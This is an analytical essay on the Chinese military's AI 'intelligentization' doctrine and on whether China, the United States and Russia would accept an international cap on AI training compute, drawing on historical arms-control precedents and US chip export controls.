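*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), published by the American think tank RAND, defines the three overlapping stages into which Chinese leaders divide military modernization. Mechanization gives the PLA modern weapons that match those of other major armed forces in number and quality. Informatization connects the weapons and extracts digital data from them. Intelligentization uses AI to manage the resulting mass of data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. For example, a modern destroyer belongs to the first stage. It reaches the second when it shares its radar picture with aircraft and headquarters, and the third when software analyzes all the pictures, identifies the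 threats and suggests who should fire.

The Chinese government published this view of war in July 2019 in a white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China’s National Defense in the New Era*. The official English text reads "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", but the Chinese word, *zhinenghua*, means "intelligentized", the translation used in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”*. In the same passage, the government admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanizing, urgently needed better information systems and lagged "far behind the world's leading militaries". It also warned of a growing technological gap between generations of weapons.

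The white paper called for the PLA to be generally mechanized by 2020, to "basically complete" its modernization by 2035, and to become a world-class force by the middle of the century, which most readers take to mean 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. In October 2020 the Party's Central Committee added a goal for 2027, the centenary of the PLA itself. Xi repeated it in his report to the Party Congress in October 2022 and called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. The Party has never published detailed criteria for meeting any of these goals. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, though this would not mean he had decided to invade.

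China's five-year plans have the same aim. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that in the Fourteenth plan (2021 to 2025), the government told the PLA to speed up the combined development of all three stages. In its recommendations for the Fifteenth (2026 to 2030), the Party calls for faster development of unmanned and intelligent forces. The final version of that plan is noncommittal about general AI, which suggests that the military is not waiting for a breakthrough in that field.

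It is less clear how far the details are official. The National Defense University teaches senior officers from the textbook *Science of Military Strategy*, and China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* lists intelligentization among the additions to the 2020 edition. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads that edition as a decisive turn because it treats intelligentized war as the dominant form of future conflict and gives AI, autonomy and big data a central place in it. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, is more cautious. Its *Unmasking the Devil in the Details* argues that the textbook is not a definitive guide to Chinese strategy and that outsiders can hardly gauge its influence on PLA leaders.

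The caution seems right for the book's details. Bresnick found that by 2024 the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized war and had deliberately kept its definitions vague, and War on the Rocks has described an argument within the PLA about what the term means. But Xi and the government have repeatedly stated the aim, so the evidence for it does not depend on the textbook.

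### Data, algorithms and speed

Chinese officers expect the side that turns information into action faster to win. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element of modern war. The Pentagon considers system destruction the PLA's main theory of war. Under this theory, the PLA would paralyze an enemy by striking its communication networks, sensors and command posts. Under a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, AI would help find the enemy's weak points. Both concepts require more data than any staff can read and algorithms to sort it.

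*PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, applies the idea to the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. Wang and colleagues found that between January 2024 and July 2025 it published one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen kill chains. Contributors included officers of an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, and researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences. In March 2025, Xi told military delegates to the national legislature to speed up the development of "new quality combat power". Major General Lu Yuanchen said that winning future wars required stronger research in emerging fields such as AI and big data.

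Another major general, Zeng Haiqing, expects intelligent combat systems to make "instant kills" possible by shortening the OODA loop, the cycle in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Some PLA writers have predicted a battlefield "singularity", a point beyond which machines would fight too fast for humans to follow.

If staffs are too slow to read the data, a force needs software that prepares choices for commanders. The claim that commanders themselves are too slow to choose is much harder to reconcile with human control, because it implies that the force needs machines that choose for them.

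### Finding and striking a ship

Suppose the PLA wants to hit a hostile destroyer far out at sea with a ballistic missile that takes ten minutes to arrive. American doctrine, as Probasco and colleagues summarize it, divides such a strike into six steps: finding the target, fixing it (establishing where and what it is), tracking it, choosing a weapon and a moment, engaging, and assessing the damage. The table covers the time from satellite image to launch, using invented figures.

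| Step | Informatized force | Minutes | Intelligentized force | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Analysts search the image for ships | 30 | Software marks every ship | 2 |
| Fix | Staff compare the image with radar data and radio intercepts | 25 | Software combines the data and ranks likely warships | 3 |
| Choose | Planners check which units are in range and ready | 20 | Software proposes a unit and a time | 2 |
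| Approve | A commander hears the staff and decides | 10 | A commander reads the proposal and decides | 3 |
| Launch | The crew prepares and fires | 5 | The crew prepares and fires | 5 |
| Total | | 90 | | 15 |

An informatized force uses networks to carry data to people, who interpret it. Intelligentization shifts that interpretation to software, and people check the result.

The time matters because the destroyer keeps moving, at 30 knots or about 56 kilometers an hour, in a direction the PLA can't know in advance. When the missile arrives, the ship could be anywhere in a circle around its position in the image, with a radius equal to its speed multiplied by the time elapsed. The informatized force takes 100 minutes, including the missile's flight, so the radius is 93 kilometers and the circle covers about 27,000 square kilometers. The intelligentized force takes 25 minutes, so the radius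 is 23 kilometers and the circle covers about 1,700 square kilometers, a sixteenth of the area.

If the missile's radar can search within 25 kilometers of its aim point, the intelligentized force's missile will have the destroyer in range, while the informatized force's missile will cover about 7 percent of the circle.

The software can also handle many ships at once. In the informatized force, analysts and planners spend 75 minutes on each ship before a commander sees it, so a single team working through 40 ships one after another would need 50 hours.

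Better sensors could provide part of the same benefit, however. If another satellite passes just before the launch and a data link carries the new position to the crew, the ship can move only during the ten minutes of flight. The radius is then about nine kilometers, less than half of what the intelligentized force achieves with one image. The ship would still have to be recognized in the new image almost immediately, but simple recognition software could do that.

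Removing the commander's three-minute approval gains little here, because it only reduces the radius from 23 to about 20 kilometers. The claim that humans are too slow is more convincing in defense. A ship's crew has half a minute to respond to a sea-skimming missile that appears over the horizon 30 kilometers away and travels at a kilometer per second. But navies have let defensive guns such as the American Phalanx fire automatically since the 1980s, decades before large language models existed.

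Three minutes may also be too short for real control, because the commander in the intelligentized force would see one proposal and have no time to study the images behind it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA in November 2026 that the PLA wants AI to act faster than its adversaries. He worried that, without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

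### From the doctrine to a refusal

An officer who accepts the doctrine could argue that a cap would undermine the whole intelligentization program, whereas a treaty against one kind of weapon would only deprive the PLA of that weapon. Xi has ordered the PLA to become a world-class force by mid-century, and intelligentization is the stage in which it is supposed to get there. The program covers every service, from submarines to supply depots, and depends on AI that keeps improving. Under a cap, the PLA would reach its 2035 deadline with roughly the AI it has now.

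Many Chinese strategists would find a cap worse because of its timing. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, as a driver might pass a faster car on a bend. The United States built its lead in ships, aircraft and submarines over decades, but in military AI every country is still close to the start. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, hopes intelligentization will open a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries. A cap imposed during this transition would preserve the current ranking of military powers.

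Whether the PLA is "world-class" depends on what other armed forces have, though, so a cap that also bound the United States would lower the standard China has to reach. That should appeal to officers who think China would lose an open race.

The argument also assumes that better military AI requires larger models, which a cap on training compute would forbid. If the PLA could intelligentize with smaller models, a cap would slow only part of the program.

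### How much of it needs frontier models

Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) provide the best public evidence of what the PLA is trying to buy. They examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to attract bids from Chinese companies. They used keywords and a language model to select these from a larger collection, had the model translate them, and read a large subset themselves.

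Such requests show what the PLA wants, but not whether any supplier delivered a working product. The collection contains no classified purchases or major weapons. The researchers did not count requests by type because many fit several types or give too little detail.

Most of the PLA's targeting requests concern finding, fixing and tracking targets. The PLA asked for software to combine data from different sensors and track surface ships, recognize submarines by sound, and help missiles tell targets from background clutter. It also wanted to learn normal shipping patterns from the identification signals that most vessels broadcast, so that unusual movements would stand out. Much of this responds to American strength at sea.

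Software that recognizes ships needs very little computation by the standards of a cap. A program of this kind might use about 10^11 operations to examine an image, and about three times as many to learn from it. If the PLA trained it on a million images and went through the set a hundred times, the total would be

3 × 10^11 × 10^6 × 10^2 = 3 × 10^19 operations.

That is about one three-hundredth of the 10^22 operations that the MIRI draft treaty would let anyone use without approval. By the draft's figures, 16 leading chips could in theory do the work in half an hour.

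An extra sensor may help the PLA find warships more than a larger model would. Suppose a search area contains 500 ships, five of them hostile warships. Software that classifies 95 percent of ships correctly will flag nearly all five, but also about 25 of the other 495, so only about one flagged ship in six is a real target. Software that is right 99 percent of the time raises that share to one in two. If the PLA instead keeps the weaker software and requires confirmation from a second, independent sensor that is also 95 percent accurate, the share rises to almost four in five, provided that a decoy can't fool both sensors.

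Other parts of the program do need large models. Probasco and colleagues found one request to coordinate "large foundation models" that would draw on video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources, and another for a system built on a language model that would gather information from the internet on whom to influence and how. PLA writers also hope that generative AI could build combat simulations from plain-language descriptions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*. A model that advises a commander on a campaign has to handle unanticipated questions, so general ability probably matters more there than in recognizing ships. The PLA is particularly interested in such advice because it distrusts its own officers' judgment.

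Some requests named models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, three times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Under that draft, the PLA could keep using V3, but DeepSeek could not train a new model with that many operations. The PLA would lose the most in cyber operations.

Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read were for small sums, which suggests modest models. Many set deadlines of three to six months, which is enough time to adapt an existing model but hardly enough to build a leading one. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* describes a separate study of 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the same two years. It found that established defense companies led, and those companies do not train China's largest models. However, the PLA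 would probably not advertise for bids if it were training a very large model of its own.

Large models might also help with the modest tasks. The PLA has few pictures of enemy ships in combat, and a model that has already learned from billions of ordinary images needs fewer military ones. Chinese authors recommend this method, called transfer learning. But adapting an existing model takes little additional computation, so it should stay well within the MIRI draft's limits.

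A cap set at today's largest models, or even somewhat below them, would therefore not affect most of the capabilities the PLA has publicly said it wants. The case for refusing a cap is stronger for 2049 than for 2027, because nobody knows which abilities will decide a war in twenty years, and a planner looking that far ahead has good reason to keep every option open. But this is a much weaker argument than the claim that a cap would halt the program.

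### What Chinese authors doubt

CSET has also studied what Chinese specialists tell one another. Bresnick searched a database of Chinese academic papers from 2020 to 2022, found 130 relevant to military AI and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, defense industry engineers and researchers 16, and academics at other universities 12. Authors may not know about secret work, and those who do can't publish it. They may also censor themselves, though that would make the criticism they do publish more telling.

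Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead in military AI. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote that China's military intelligence systems were "still in [their] infancy" compared with those of other powers, which Bresnick suspects is an exaggeration.

Many of the complaints are about data. Researchers from the Dalian Naval Academy noted that the PLA still records some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so software that works in training may fail in battle. Other writers said that the PLA often cannot send data from a sensor to a processing center in real time, and that jamming can cut the links to drones.

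Several of these doubts apply to the ship strike. Some authors noted that sea conditions make ships hard to detect and that military vessels are hard to tell from civilian ones in crowded waters. The two minutes for "find" and the three for "fix" depend on the PLA having solved both problems and on its communications surviving an attack. If its communications fail, the intelligentized force would have to rely on its analysts.

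The PLA's command structure could also use up the time saved. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that centralized decision-making may keep the PLA from making full use of decision-support software. If the commander in the example had to refer the proposal upwards and wait 30 minutes for approval, the radius would grow from 23 to 48 kilometers.

The Chinese writers whom Bresnick cites also distrusted the systems themselves. They worried that people can't tell how neural networks reach their conclusions, that an enemy could corrupt the training data, and that no test could cover every situation in a war. Some feared that humans might not be able to fully control such systems and that errors could start or escalate a conflict. Most thought that AI could encourage preemptive strikes and arms races.

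That last finding may partly reflect Bresnick's search, which paired AI with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability" and so was bound to find many authors who were thinking about stability. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 2024 and 2025, mostly in 16 journals with PLA ties, and found little about escalation or loss of control. The writers they reviewed were concerned with scarce data, officers who understand AI poorly, hidden back doors and "information cocoons", in which software narrows what a commander sees.

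Concern about escalation may have faded between the two periods, it may always have been stronger among academics than among officers, or censors may have become stricter. An earlier CSET study of 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 also examined arguments about strategic stability, so the subject was not new to Chinese authors in 2020.

These doubts do not amount to support for a cap. The authors mostly propose more research, better sensors, common standards and more testing. Bresnick concludes that they appear to favor developing the new systems despite their fears, because they see these systems as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. Their doubts do suggest that Chinese officers might accept rules on some subjects, such as testing or AI in nuclear command.

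### Intelligentization without an arms race

At the REAIM summit in February 2026, Li Chijiang's delegation promised to stay out of an AI arms race and committed to "advance military intelligentization", according to Geopolitechs' translation of the foreign ministry's account. The delegation described intelligentization as a major trend in armed forces worldwide. It also called for "human-centered" military AI and weapons that always remain under human control.

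On one reading, these commitments are consistent. Li promised restraint in how China uses AI and competes over it, but no limit on how capable its AI may become. A government that believes it is behind can sincerely regard its own program as catching up. The 2019 white paper similarly blamed the United States for seeking "absolute military superiority" and called for a faster Chinese move to intelligent forces.

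China's position on autonomous weapons supports this reading. In April 2018 its delegation in Geneva endorsed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but said it should not cover developing them. China later defined unacceptable weapons by five characteristics. If a weapon must have all five, the definition would not cover the ship strike even without a commander, because the software is designed to distinguish warships from ferries and does not keep learning on its own.

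On the other reading, the promises conflict with the program. Fu's hope for a generational gap over the armed forces of developed countries is hard to reconcile with Li's request that every state stop pursuing absolute advantage. A doctrine that values speed above almost everything also puts constant pressure on human control, because the enemy can use the time an officer spends checking a proposal. Li also promised transparency, but the PLA has not explained its concept of intelligentized war, and the procurement requests that CSET studied are no longer online.

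China's record on nuclear weapons helps show what it means by avoiding an arms race. In the 2019 white paper, the State Council Information Office wrote that China did not engage in any nuclear arms race and kept its forces at the minimum its security required. SIPRI estimated the Chinese arsenal at 290 warheads that year and at about 600 in 2025. It remains far smaller than the American and Russian arsenals, so Chinese officials can still claim that China is not racing. But the pledge evidently allowed China to double its arsenal in six years, and a similar pledge about AI would probably allow substantial growth too.

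The first reading is more convincing on capability, because Li never promised to limit it. The second is more convincing on human control, where the PLA would have to give up some of the speed it wants. China's response to a rule requiring commanders to spend a minimum time examining the evidence before each strike would help to decide between them. China could accept such a rule without training a smaller model, but the rule would slow every kill chain the PLA is trying to speed up.

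## AI as a foundation of national power

Officers who plan for intelligentized warfare value AI for what it could do in battle. Officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow also describe it as a basis of economic and scientific strength. That leads to an objection to caps that doesn't depend on any war plan:

1. Governments have used arms control to limit particular weapons, such as intermediate-range missiles.
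2. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that improves many activities across an economy, as electricity does.
3. A cap on AI would therefore hold back industry, science, intelligence work and military supply all at once.
4. No state agrees to limit its power as a whole.

Officials usually say only that AI matters to everything and let listeners draw the conclusion. There is good evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology, but weaker evidence for the claims about what a cap would hold back and what states refuse.

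### A cap on electricity in 1900

Suppose the great powers had agreed in 1900 not to build any electrical generator larger than one megawatt, about the size of the biggest steam-turbine generators then running. Navies would have lost nothing at first, because searchlights and wireless sets needed a tiny fraction of that power. But by 1912 a British firm was building a 25-megawatt generator for Chicago. Under the agreement, Chicago would have needed 25 machines, which would have burned more coal to produce the same electricity. More expensive electricity would have slowed industries that were still small in 1900, such as the aluminum smelters that later supplied aircraft factories.

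A war ministry that had agreed to cap its use of electricity could not have estimated the loss when it signed. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how electricity changed warfare, notes that even the most perceptive military observers of the time did not foresee its effects. A ministry facing a cap on AI today is in a similar position, and has some reason not to sign away benefits it can't yet list.

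A cap on AI could deprive a country of abilities, whereas the generator cap of 1900 would only have made electricity more expensive. Twenty-five small generators supply as much power as one large one. Copies of a small AI model can answer more questions in total, 25 times as many with 25 copies, but they may all fail on a question that a larger model could answer. Under the cap, spending more would not provide that ability until researchers found more efficient ways to train models.

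The comparison with electricity also leaves out the reason for a cap. Limiting generators in 1900 sounds absurd partly because large generators turned out to be safe. If engineers had thought a two-megawatt machine might destroy the city around it, a limit would have sounded prudent, however useful electricity was. Supporters of a cap on AI claim that very capable models could be dangerous on that kind of scale. An official who rejects the cap because AI resembles electricity still has to show that this claim is wrong, or that the benefits are worth the danger.

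### What the scholarship implies about caps

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) wrote that AI resembles the combustion engine or electricity more than a weapon, and called it "the ultimate enabler". It can steer machines such as drones, interpret information, or help commanders direct a battle. The same technique can label vacation photographs or find vehicles in military drone video, as the Pentagon's Project Maven set out to do, so a limit on the technique would affect both uses.

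Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, systems built for a single task, which need far less computation than the models that proposed caps would restrict. He also argued that a technology changes the balance of power mostly through how armed forces organize around it. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first valued its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield and overtook Britain. A cap on training would leave armed forces free to reorganize around the models they already have.

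Ding and Dafoe take their definition of a general-purpose technology from economic history. Such a technology keeps improving, spreads into many uses, and brings its full benefits only when other technologies change to suit it. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor. Ding and Dafoe expect military gains from general-purpose technologies to come similarly, across many activities, after long delays, and partly through more productive industry.

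They also argue that an army can exploit such a technology only if its country has a strong civilian industry in it. They support this by comparing Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian army sponsored research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than any other customer, but Russia had few skilled electricians and no leading electrical company. In 1914 Germany destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg and took about 100,000 prisoners, partly because the Russians lacked signal equipment and sent messages that the Germans could read. When the war cut off foreign parts, Russian industry could not make them.

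To check whether Russia was just poorer or more backward in general, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which depended much less on a broad industrial base. The Russian navy came much closer to the British in submarines, which suggests that the weakness lay in the electrical industry. Ding and Dafoe concede that a single case can't prove a general theory.

Neither work sets out to assess a cap, but both are relevant to one. A cap on American companies would limit the Pentagon because it uses their models. Ding and Dafoe's findings suggest that a weaker civilian industry would also hurt the Pentagon.

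Ding and Dafoe's other findings suggest that a cap would do less harm. They think a large supply of ordinary AI engineers matters more to an armed force than star researchers or the most advanced systems, and a cap on the largest training runs would not stop those engineers from working. They also expect the largest military effects to come late, perhaps not until the 2050s if AI follows the timetable of electricity. They made that estimate in 2021, before ChatGPT. Two million people a week now use GenAI.mil, which shows that AI tools can reach an armed force much faster than electric equipment did. Wide use does not show that the tools have made the force fight better, however, and Ding and Dafoe warned against confusing rapid technical progress with rapid military change.

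The argument that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity also fits badly with the fear of falling a few months behind. Horowitz, in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, expects first movers to gain only a limited advantage from a general-purpose technology that many countries and companies are developing at once. Ding and Dafoe disagree that laggards will necessarily catch up, but they argue that the advantage builds over decades and comes from the industrial base. On either view, having the best model six months early should matter little. An official who refuses a cap both because AI is like electricity and because a six-month lead matters needs to explain why a technology that spreads so widely would give a large advantage to whoever is briefly ahead.

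### Washington and Beijing

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 describes an "AI-first" force "from front to back", with a chatbot platform for three million personnel. The memorandum sets this within a larger national effort, opening with an order in which Trump linked American dominance in AI to human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Hegseth told the department to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors were spending on AI, and on a federal computing platform for scientific research. He ordered officials to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

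The White House's AI Action Plan is more direct about the economy. It predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits", according to *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper by the Washington consultancy American Global Strategies. Annett and Giordano (2026), giving their own views in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an essay from the Pentagon's National Defense University, read the department's strategy as making AI, in their words, "a central pillar of national power".

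Annett and Giordano also point out that when AI runs through everything a military does, corrupted data or a manipulated model can damage all of it, and pressure to adopt quickly can leave less time for evaluation. AI's breadth is therefore a source of risk as well as a reason to want more of it. They recommend clearer doctrine and better training, but do not suggest a cap.

China's State Council published its national AI plan in July 2017. Horowitz quotes its description of AI as a "major strategic opportunity" and its aim to "build China's first mover advantage". The plan aimed for China to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than one trillion yuan and related industries worth ten times as much. It covered manufacturing, farming, medicine, courts and city planning as well as defense. A cap on training would therefore affect a program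 that Beijing justifies mostly by economic growth.

The plan also called for military-civil fusion, a policy of sharing technology, people and laboratories between civilian industry and the armed forces. For example, a university team that trains software to find tumors in medical scans might help a naval institute find submarines in sonar recordings. Xi made the policy a national strategy and in 2017 became chairman of a new commission to run it.

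China's policy of military-civil fusion treats civilian companies' work as a source of military strength, which gives Chinese officers a direct reason to oppose a cap on those companies. In practice the two sectors appear less closely joined, since established defense companies lead in the PLA's AI contracts. Fusion has also hurt China abroad, because Beijing's announcement that it wanted civilian technology to serve the army made it easier for Washington to justify restrictions on Chinese civilian buyers.

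### Putin's "ruler of the world", revised

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and added that he would not want anyone to monopolize the field. Few officials have linked AI to national power so strongly, and Western writers have quoted the "ruler of the world" line ever since.

On 26 November 2026, Putin took back part of this remark at a Moscow conference held by Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops one of Russia's main language models. He said that the situation had changed dramatically and that owning even the latest generation of AI "no longer guarantees technological superiority", according to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). He said a country would also have to reorganize its management, factories, economy and social services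 so that people and machines worked well together. Ding and Dafoe make much the same point about electric motors.

Putin wants Russia to build its own large general AI models. TASS's summary *IN BRIEF* quotes him as saying that Russia is "betting on sovereign foundation models". Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that he proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036 and ordered the development of large and small nuclear power plants to supply AI. But he also warned that giant computing centers were becoming more expensive and might not pay off, so he does not seem to be planning to compete on size.

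His main reason was dependence on foreigners. He said Russia must not return to a situation in which someone presses a "button" and everything stops working, or in which foreign software secretly serves its makers. Western companies, he said, had "simply left" Russian enterprises, as many did after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He also feared that models trained on foreign values would pass those values on to millions of Russians. The worry about supply has a long history in Russia, whose army depended on foreign electrical parts when it lost at Tannenberg.

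These concerns suggest that Russia's objection to a cap differs from the American and Chinese ones. Russian companies have far fewer advanced chips than their American and Chinese competitors, so a ceiling on the largest training runs would constrain them less. But the veto that the MIRI draft gives American and Chinese inspectors would conflict with Putin's demand that Russia itself set the requirements for the safety, quality and behavior of its models.

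He wanted Russia to set its own limits on how AI is used, by defining which actions AI agents may not take without human supervision, and to insure people against the agents' mistakes. But he said it was impossible to block the technology itself. His remarks came from a speech about the economy, so they are good evidence of state policy but indirect evidence of what the defense ministry thinks.

### Uranium, chemicals and encryption

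Governments have restricted several technologies with large civilian uses, so a technology's civilian value has not always kept it out of international control.

Nuclear reactors mostly use uranium enriched until 3 to 5 percent of its atoms are the type that splits easily, while weapons designers want about 90 percent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly 190 states have promised not to make nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections of their civilian plants. In 2015 Iran went further and agreed to enrich no higher than 3.67 percent for 15 years and to keep no more than 300 kilograms, in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly reported that it was complying. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran began breaking the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent.

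States can accept numerical caps on technology they value, as Iran did for uranium enrichment, which its government valued for energy and prestige. The agreement had to limit both the stockpile and the enrichment percentage, because most of the work of reaching weapons grade is already done when uranium reaches reactor grade. Similarly, the MIRI draft sets a lower ceiling for further training of older models because a laboratory could otherwise turn a permitted model into a forbidden one.

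However, the treaty is a poor precedent for persuading the three powers. It lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their nuclear weapons, and the three powers have never agreed to a binding limit on their production of bomb material. Nuclear technology also has a much narrower range of uses than AI. Ding and Dafoe call the links between civilian and military nuclear technology "muted", and a country can run its hospitals, offices and farms without enriching uranium.

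Chemistry is closer to AI in its breadth of uses. Factories use thiodiglycol to make ink and dye, but it can be turned into mustard gas in one step. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers such substances, and the United States, China and Russia have all joined it. Its members promise not to develop or use any toxic chemical as a weapon, and to open chemical plants to international inspectors. Each may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed agents, for research, medicine and protection. By July 2023 the members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. But the convention has not prevented all chemical attacks. Investigators found that Syria's air force used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined, and Western governments accuse Russia of poisoning opponents with an undeclared nerve agent, which Russia denies.

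The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that the United States, China and Russia can accept intrusive rules across a whole industry. Those rules restrict the purposes chemicals can be used for and tightly limit a few substances with little commercial use, but they don't cap the size of chemical plants or the skill of chemists. The convention is therefore a good precedent for limiting how AI is used but a weak one for capping its capability.

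American controls on encryption were much closer to a capability cap because they set a numerical limit. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally could not export software with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days by trying possible values on idle computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken him 65,536 times as long.

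The limit on strong encryption failed because programmers had already put it on the internet for free, foreign companies sold it, and online shops needed it to protect credit cards. The Clinton administration had dropped most of the restrictions by early 2000. While they lasted, they left foreign customers with weaker protection and did little to stop anyone determined to keep a secret. They never limited the American government's own encryption.

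AI resembles uranium while a developer is training a large model, because training needs expensive equipment in large buildings. Once finished, the model resembles encryption, because it is a file that anyone can copy. Horowitz likewise writes that high computing costs keep competitors out but that finished algorithms spread easily as software. A cap on training would apply at the stage where control has a better record, but it would come too late for any dangerous model already released.

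Limits on greenhouse gases support the fourth premise better than any of these weapons cases do. Nearly every part of an economy emits these gases, so a limit on emissions, like a limit on AI, reaches far beyond the armed forces. In 1997 industrialized countries negotiated binding limits at Kyoto. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries, and the United States never ratified the treaty. China had no limit. Russia ratified in 2004 with a limit well above its emissions. All three avoided a cap that would have constrained their economies, although the European Union and Japan accepted one. This suggests that large powers find broad caps hard to accept, though other states sometimes accept them.

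### Which uses a training cap would reach

The third premise depends on what sort of AI the cap restricts. The cap would not affect small programs, such as the PLA's ship-recognition software and programs that predict when an engine will fail or how many spare parts will be needed.

Many newer applications share one large model. A company may use the same model to answer customers, write code and summarize contracts, and a defense ministry may use it to search intercepted messages. A cap would let every user keep the current model but delay the next one for all of them.

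A cap of 10^26 operations would affect only the largest developers, but the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 would forbid new models as large as DeepSeek's V3, which thousands of ordinary applications use. Officials who say that a cap would hold back the whole economy are therefore exaggerating if it is set at 10^26, but have a reasonable point if it is set at 10^24.

A cap would still sacrifice future gains, but rivals that accepted the same cap would lose theirs too. Suppose better models would have added 0.3 percentage points to annual growth in two economies of equal size. After ten years under a cap, each would be about 3 percent smaller than it could have been, and they would still be equal. The loss would matter to a government that cares about its citizens' income, but not to one that cares mainly about its power relative to a rival, provided that the cap slowed both economies equally.

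### American limits on chips for China

Since 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's AI by restricting its access to the chips used for training. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. It extended the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights of some trained models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

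The policy then loosened for a while. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licenses to ship Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips to China, and required them to judge each case. It kept existing restrictions on military buyers and limited shipments of each product to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States.

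The United States tightened its export rules again on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centers, where the earlier rules did not clearly apply. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers Russia, so Putin had a new example of a foreign "button" a week before his speech.

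Exporters must also get licenses for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds the United Arab Emirates to that list. It also notes that the government formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model files. Industry and allied governments had protested the rule. Whatever its motive, Washington has dropped the control on model files, which resembled the old encryption controls, and kept its controls on hardware.

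The 750-chip threshold suggests that American officials want to keep Chinese companies from training frontier models. According to the MIRI draft's figures for the H100, 750 of these chips need about 16 days to perform 10^24 operations, about five months for 10^25 and more than four years for 10^26. A Chinese company that rented just under the limit could train a model with ten times the computation the draft allows, but it could not reach the frontier in a useful time at one site. The rule would also treat data centers that pool their computing as one.

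Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the restrictions exempt systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, but not systems that can generate new content. A shop could rent computing power above the threshold to recommend products, but not to run a chatbot that also answers questions about them. The exemption is evidence that a government can limit computation without stopping all commercial AI. Its narrowness is evidence against this, since the drafters found no simple way to separate harmless uses of general models from the rest.

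US policy is based on the belief that limiting inputs can limit AI capability. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes US export controls as part of an effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power for frontier models, for civilian as well as military purposes. The US government therefore can't consistently claim that AI is too widespread to limit at all.

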